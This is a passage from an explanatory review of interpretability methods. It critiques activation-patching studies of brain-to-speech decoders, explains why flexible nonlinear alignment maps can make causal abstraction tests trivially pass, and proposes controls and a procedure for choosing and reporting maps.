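Brain-to-speech decoders work from electrical recordings of the brain. The two studies here use data from one participant, who said 100 Mandarin sentences aloud, mouthed them silently and imagined saying them. The decoder uses a convolutional layer followed by a recurrent network to predict a spectrogram, which a vocoder turns into sound. The researchers scored the spectrogram by its correlation with the correct one, so the vocoder can't affect these results.

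Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*, patched a whole layer from one kind of speech to another.

| Run | Correlation with the correct spectrogram |
|---|---|
| Spoken aloud, no patch | 0.752 |
| Imagined, no patch | 0.725 |
| Mouthed, no patch | 0.569 |
| Imagined, with the layer from spoken | 0.954 |
| Spoken, with the layer from imagined | 0.177 |

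They conclude that the differences between kinds of speech come mainly from the decoder's internal organisation rather than the quality of the brain signal. The patch can't support that conclusion because replacing the whole layer, like patching at the readout, makes the rest of the computation identical to the source run. The copied activations therefore also carry over the better signal.

With the same weights and recordings, the patched run should score 0.752, the same as the spoken run. It scored 0.954, so something besides the patch must have differed between the runs.

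A partial patch is more informative. Maghsoudi and Mishra kept 16 of the convolutional layer's 64 channels from a spoken sentence and filled the other 48 from another randomly chosen spoken example. A set of channels spans an axis-aligned linear subspace, so this is a subspace patch with the remaining channels scrambled. The chosen channels gave a correlation of 0.666 on imagined sentences, against 0.564 for a random block of 16. In the reverse direction, from imagined to spoken, both gave 0.575.

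The chosen channels therefore carry more useful information than a random block, at least in one direction. But 0.666 is below the 0.725 that the decoder reaches on imagined speech without a patch. Patching the channels did not improve decoding when the rest of the state came from elsewhere, so the result does not support free recombination.

Maghsoudi and Mishra also moved the activations in a straight line from one kind of speech to another and measured decoding quality at the quarter points. It changed smoothly, almost linearly at the convolutional layer and less regularly at the recurrent one. They infer that the three kinds of speech lie on a "shared continuous causal manifold", with mouthed speech in the middle.

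A smooth change in the output is weak evidence that the line from imagined to spoken speech passes close to real mouthed states. The network is continuous, so small steps between any two states tend to produce small changes in the output, whether or not natural states lie along the way. A correlation score can't show that the line passes near mouthed states either. Mouthed speech also has the lowest decoding quality of the three, rather than falling between imagined and spoken speech.

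In a follow-up, *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders*, Maghsoudi, Mishra and Dutta (2026) patched selected neurons and left the rest of the base state unchanged, using the same sentence as base and source. Patching a single neuron changed the correlation by only about 0.0001 on average. They then ranked the neurons by these effects and patched increasingly large groups of them. For mouthed and imagined sentences, decoding first improved and then got worse, which they attribute to interference from the additional neurons.

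The curve could rise and fall even if effects simply added up, because the total would rise while the ranking still had helpful neurons left and fall once it reached harmful ones. When the patch went from spoken to mouthed speech, however, 94 percent of the 512 recurrent neurons had a positive effect on their own, so additive effects would keep the curve rising until about the 481st neuron. Interference becomes more plausible because Maghsoudi and colleagues describe the useful groups as compact, which suggests an earlier peak and therefore a nonlinear response.

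They also checked whether different sources of speech relied on the same neurons. In the recurrent network, the top-ranked neurons overlapped roughly five to eight times as much as expected by chance, while in the convolutional layer they overlapped no more than expected by chance. This is good evidence that the recurrent network reuses neurons across sources of speech. The researchers never rotated the axes, so they didn't test whether those neurons form the right subspace.

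### The comparison these studies leave out

None of these seven studies compares a linear interchange with a nonlinear one. Such a comparison would require fitting both to the same pairs of recordings, swapping the same variable with each, and testing them on new pairs. Momeni and colleagues came close to this comparison with their word-repetition network, but that network did not process sound.

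Audio-language models are the best place to try subspace patching, since their own layers process the edit and their answers are easy to score. The recordings that Peng and Nuchged used provide suitable pairs, in which one speaker says the same words in two ways. The two recordings would have to be aligned in time, and the patch would have to cover the frames that carry the intonation. A patch at the answer position might succeed by transferring only the model's choice between "question" and "statement".

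## Using nonlinear maps without making the test empty

A linear subspace can miss a variable that the network uses, as it did in the small recurrent networks with the onion code. We can address this by replacing the rotation with a nonlinear map. We then transform the state, swap coordinates in the transformed space, and transform back. But if the map is flexible enough, the test will support almost any hypothesis about almost any network, so a good score is not evidence for the hypothesis being tested.

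### Swapping coordinates through a nonlinear map

Let $\phi$ be an invertible function that turns a hidden state into an equally long list of coordinates. Researchers call it an alignment map. Write $\phi(h) = (u, r)$, where $u$ holds the coordinates assigned to the variable and $r$ holds the rest. The patch is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = \phi^{-1}(u_s, r_b)$$

If $\phi$ is a rotation, this is the usual subspace patch.

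Polar coordinates solve the earlier problem in which an arrow's angle stored a token's identity and its length stored the token's position. The base (2, 0) becomes (0°, 2) and the source (0, 1) becomes (90°, 1), so replacing the base's angle with the source's gives (90°, 2). In the original coordinates this is (0, 2), which no single-direction patch could produce.

We could write that map down because we knew the code. Otherwise we have to learn the map, and it has to remain easy to invert. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, used reversible residual networks (RevNets). A layer of this kind splits its input into halves $a$ and $b$ and computes

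$$a' = a + F(b), \qquad b' = b + G(a')$$

where $F$ and $G$ are small neural networks. To undo it, compute $b = b' - G(a')$ and then $a = a' - F(b)$. This works even if $F$ and $G$ have no inverses. Adding layers or widening $F$ and $G$ makes the map more flexible. Training works as in DAS, with the RevNet in place of the rotation.

### What an unrestricted map can do

Sutter and colleagues proved that, without a limit on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, given five assumptions:

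- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some state that makes the network choose it without a tie.
- The network has enough layers and activations to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one activation to spare in each layer.
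- The network answers every input correctly.

Under these assumptions, some alignment map gives an IIA of 1, even for swaps of several variables at once.

The assumptions are fairly mild. For the second, the paper includes a proof that transformers with random weights almost surely keep different inputs apart, ignoring rounding. In a trained feed-forward network, no two of the 1.28 million inputs checked had the same state. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though this seems rare in practice.

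The proof relies on there being far more possible states than inputs. The map gives each natural state a code in which every coordinate identifies the input. Copying one coordinate therefore copies everything about the source, including the value of the hypothesized variable. A code that mixes coordinates from two inputs belongs to no natural state, so the map can be chosen to send it to an unused state that produces the answer the algorithm predicts.

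### A false hypothesis that passes

Suppose a network outputs 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they don't. Its hidden state has two activations. The first holds the answer, and the network outputs 1 if it is above 0.5. The second identifies which of the four possible inputs the network received, as a number from 0 to 3, but later layers don't use it.

| Input | Hidden state | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
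| 01 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 10 | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| 11 | (0, 3) | (3, 3) |

The hypothesis is that this layer stores the first bit for later layers to compare with the second. It is false because the network has already compared the two bits by this point. With base 01 and source 10, the hypothesis predicts an answer of 0, since the source's first bit and the base's second bit are both 1. It also predicts 0 if we swap the base and source.

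The linear test correctly rejects the hypothesis, because no linear subspace can pass both tests. The states for 01 and 10 both have a first activation of 1. If patching from 10 into 01 lowers this activation by some amount, the reverse patch raises it by the same amount. At least one patched state therefore has a first activation of 1 or more, and the network outputs 1 for that state.

A nonlinear map can pass them all. Let the first coordinate of the code stand for the variable. Copying it from the code for input 10 into the code for input 01 gives the mixed code (2, 1), which no input produces. We define the inverse map to send (2, 1) to the state (0, 0.01), where the network outputs 0. We choose suitable states for the other eleven mixed codes in the same way. To make the network fit a different hypothesis, we only have to change where the inverse map sends the mixed codes.

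| Base | Source | Code after the swap | Answer if the variable is the first bit | Answer if the variable is the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 10 | (2, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 01 | (1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| 00 | 11 | (3, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 00 | (0, 3) | 1 | 0 |

The map is a lookup table that contains the algorithm, and the network only reads out the answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues more generally that exact agreement under interventions does not show where a network represents each variable.

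Checking for unnatural states might not expose the trick. The patched state (0, 0.01) is only 0.01 away from the natural state for 00, so later layers would also behave almost normally. The general proof also allows choosing patched states close to natural ones. If a natural input clearly produces an answer, states close enough to that input's state will produce the same answer, and infinitely many of them are unused.

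### What trained maps find

A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that training will find it, so Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. With the identity map, which leaves the state unchanged, they searched for individual neurons to swap. The linear map is a rotation, as in DAS, and the nonlinear map is a RevNet.

They began with hierarchical equality, the DAS paper's task with two pairs of objects. Their feed-forward network had three layers of 16 units and was over 99 percent accurate. They tested three hypotheses: that the network computes whether each pair matches, that it computes this only for the left pair, and that it stores the first object unchanged.

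They then used indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The hypothesised variable records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, as in "Juana and Kristi… Kristi gave it to Juana". The map acted on the middle layer, and each patch swapped half of the coordinates. Only the two largest models learned the task.

| Network and hypothesis | Solves the task? | IIA, linear map | IIA, RevNet |
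|---|---|---|---|
| Trained feed-forward, equality of both pairs or the left pair | Yes | Drops sharply in layer 3 | Near perfect in every layer |
| Trained feed-forward, identity of the first object | Yes | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Untrained feed-forward, equality of both pairs | No | Lower than the RevNet's | Over 0.8 in layer 1 |
| Trained Pythia-410M, name order | Yes | Close to perfect | Perfect |
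| Trained Pythia-31M and 70M, name order | No | – | Below perfect |
| Untrained Pythia, all four sizes, name order | No | – | Perfect |

The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, the equality variables seemed easy to find early in the feed-forward network and hard to find in its last layer. With RevNets, this difference disappeared. A researcher who used only one kind of map could easily attribute its effects to the layers.

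The results for untrained networks are more troubling, because those networks can't do the task. The results also go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network answers correctly. In the feed-forward experiment, the test inputs were new random vectors, so memorisation can't explain an IIA above 0.8. The RevNet must have learned something general about equality and added it to the untrained network.

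A failed nonlinear test doesn't prove that the variable is absent. RevNets stayed near chance on the hypothesis that the network stores the first object, although a suitable map exists according to the theorem. With 1.28 million training examples, even the training IIA didn't exceed 0.55, but with only 1,000 it was above 0.99, so the RevNet was probably too small to fit the full set. The states still contained the information, but in tiny differences. In layer 3, the closest states with the same two equality values were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest with different values were about 0.015 apart.

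Training these maps is also unreliable. The small Pythia models needed higher numerical precision, and the loss for one untrained model barely changed for thousands of steps, then fell suddenly. In one of five further training runs of Pythia-410M, no map aligned the model with the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues suspect they had not tuned the maps' training well enough.

### Linear maps can supply answers too

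During Pythia-410M's training, the linear map's IIA followed the model's accuracy much more closely than the RevNet's did. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet had near-perfect IIA from the start. The linear map therefore seems more reliable, though Sutter and colleagues found that its IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, and they acknowledge that linear maps may "learn the task" as well.

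A rotation has enough free parameters to do so. Pythia-410M's hidden states have 1,024 activations, and choosing a 512-dimensional subspace requires setting 512 × 512 = 262,144 independent numbers, compared with 1,023 for a single direction. Training sets these numbers to make the patched answers match the algorithm, whether or not the unpatched model answers correctly. Makelov and colleagues' experiment with a random feed-forward block had already shown that a trained direction can change GPT-2's output through untrained weights.

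*Parasite Features* (2026) reports a related problem with linear maps, some of which connect two causally unrelated features that together imitate the hypothesised variable. In one test, a map let the gender of the subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Adding a general linear map to the rotation made such false pathways more likely, but rotations alone missed meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map. Restricting the map to linear functions reduces the risk of a false positive but doesn't remove it.

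### When a mapping explains something

Philosophers met a version of this problem in the 1980s and 1990s, when Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, almost any object implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations. In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues treat the new theorem as a stronger triviality argument, because it holds even when the right causal relations are required.

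They accept the theorem's conclusion if the class of allowed maps has no limits, since on their account a network implements an algorithm relative to such a class. The resulting interventions are also modular. For someone who wants only to control a fixed set of behaviours, an unrestricted map provides everything a causal explanation could.

But we usually want more than that. Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation should also help predict what a system will do on new inputs, after further learning, or in a task that nobody has fully specified. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces. If she does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, we will conclude that she was using a narrower method.

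The lookup table for the two-bit network makes no such prediction because it has no entries for new inputs. An algorithm that the network actually follows should extend to new inputs because the network has to represent them with the same variables. Geiger and colleagues therefore want the parts of the mapping to be "native to how the system works". They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps can help predict a language model's behaviour on new versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

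This is a convincing reason to value some maps above others, but it doesn't settle which class of maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues expect the right class to depend on the system and the task. They are also reassured that the theorem's maps are hard to find, writing that multilayer reversible networks could not learn them. That is true for the hypothesis about the first object, but RevNets did learn maps for untrained Pythia models.

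### Is linearity more than a convenience?

The best argument for linear maps is that later layers can easily read linearly encoded information. A neuron's input is a weighted sum of activations, so a single neuron can pick out a variable that lies along one direction. If extracting a variable takes a ten-layer RevNet, we should doubt that the next layer uses it in that form. Restricting the map to be linear also makes it possible for a hypothesis to fail, as the false hypothesis about the two-bit network did.

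This argument supports preferring linear maps, but not requiring them. Later layers are nonlinear too, and a network can use several of them to decode a variable. The small GRUs decoded their onion code over several steps, so allowing only linear maps would have ruled out the correct account of them.

How easily information can be read also depends on more than linearity. A linear map can rely on a direction along which natural states hardly vary, whereas a simple nonlinear map may use only large differences. Geiger and colleagues note a similar debate in neuroscience, where some researchers consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others consider linear maps too restrictive.

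The linear representation hypothesis can't justify a linear method in general. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all features are linear, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, and the weak one doesn't establish that any particular feature is linear. They cite work on GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear representations for relations whose terms often appear together, such as country and capital, but none for rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive. Yet they find that many papers invoke the hypothesis mainly to justify a linear method.

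That makes the argument circular if we then use the method to test the hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues suggest comparing several kinds of map instead. Linear IIA followed Pythia's accuracy, which inclined them towards the linear hypothesis, but they could not formalise that intuition.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

The oldest remedy is to restrict the map's complexity. Researchers who used probes had the same problem, because a powerful probe can compute a variable that the network never computed. They responded by plotting accuracy against complexity, or by penalizing probes for the length of their descriptions. Both methods would work for alignment maps, but neither gives a natural cutoff. A map's complexity also depends on how we write it. The polar map for the arrow takes two short formulas, while a RevNet might need several layers to approximate it.

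Another option is to limit how much the map can magnify small differences. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations using linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector. Such a limit would make differences of 0.0003 harder to exploit, but it could also exclude a variable that the network stores at small magnitude and amplifies later.

Held-out inputs make a better test when they differ from the training inputs in the right ways. In the main Pythia experiment, training and test sentences differed but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues tested on names not used in training, the RevNet no longer aligned the untrained Pythia-410M with the algorithm. The RevNet still scored perfectly on the trained model, where the linear map's IIA was also reasonably high. The paper's main text describes this as a failure to generalise, but its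 appendix shows that only the untrained model failed. This contrast between the models is the best evidence in the paper that a nonlinear map can be informative.

Still, a map can generalise because it has learned the algorithm itself, as the RevNet seems to have done with equality in the untrained feed-forward network. Holding out interventions as well as inputs makes this harder. For example, we could train the map on swaps of the left pair's equality and on swaps of the right pair's, then test it on swaps of both. We could also reuse the variable in a question left out of the map's training. A map that has learned the whole algorithm might pass the first test but is less likely to pass the second.

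An untrained network of the same design is a direct control. If a map does just as well there, its success on the trained network isn't evidence of anything the network learned. But we can't simply subtract one score from the other. Untrained Pythia models were easier to align than the trained 31M and 70M models, perhaps because the states of small models point in similar directions late in training, which makes the information harder to extract. A high control score may therefore reflect how well random weights preserve the input. If both scores are perfect, we learn only that this test can't distinguish the networks. A trained model that fails the task is a useful second control, since it has learned ordinary language statistics but not the ability in question.

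The last remedy is to fix the map before seeing any intervention results. We could fit it to unpatched states, as Wurgaft and colleagues did with their curves, or derive it from a specific theory of the code. Building the lookup table requires knowing which answer each swap should produce, so a map fitted without those answers can't contain one. However, a map fixed in advance may miss a variable the network uses. The least squares probe was also fixed in advance, and it decoded well but had no effect when used to intervene. Many maps will also fit the same natural states and differ only on mixed ones, so a researcher who tries dozens and reports the one that performs best under intervention has used the intervention results to choose the map.

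### Choosing and reporting a map

These remedies have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. The following procedure treats complexity as something to vary and report:

1. *Write down the test before fitting anything.* Choose the site, the variable, the number of coordinates to swap, the range of maps and the held-out cases. Include a rival algorithm that gives the same ordinary answers but different predictions for swaps.
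2. *Start with simple maps and increase their complexity in steps.* A reasonable order is individual neurons, a rotation, a general linear map, a map derived from a specific theory, and then RevNets of increasing depth and width. Use the same training pairs and number of swapped coordinates for all of them, with several random seeds.
3. *Fit each map again on the controls.* These are an untrained network, a trained network that fails the task if one exists, and the rival algorithm on the original network.
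4. *Score each map on new values and new combinations of swaps.* Report the network's accuracy without a patch next to IIA, and treat an IIA above that accuracy as a sign that the patch may be supplying answers.
5. *Choose the simplest map that succeeds on the held-out cases while the controls fail.* Use a separate validation set for this choice and keep the final test set for the end.
6. *Publish the scores at every level, including failures.* If a rotation succeeds and the controls fail, a more flexible map adds little. If only a nonlinear map meets that standard, try to express what it does as an explicit edit, like the onion edit, and test that edit on new cases. If every successful map also succeeds on the controls, report the test as uninformative: it counts neither for the algorithm nor against it.
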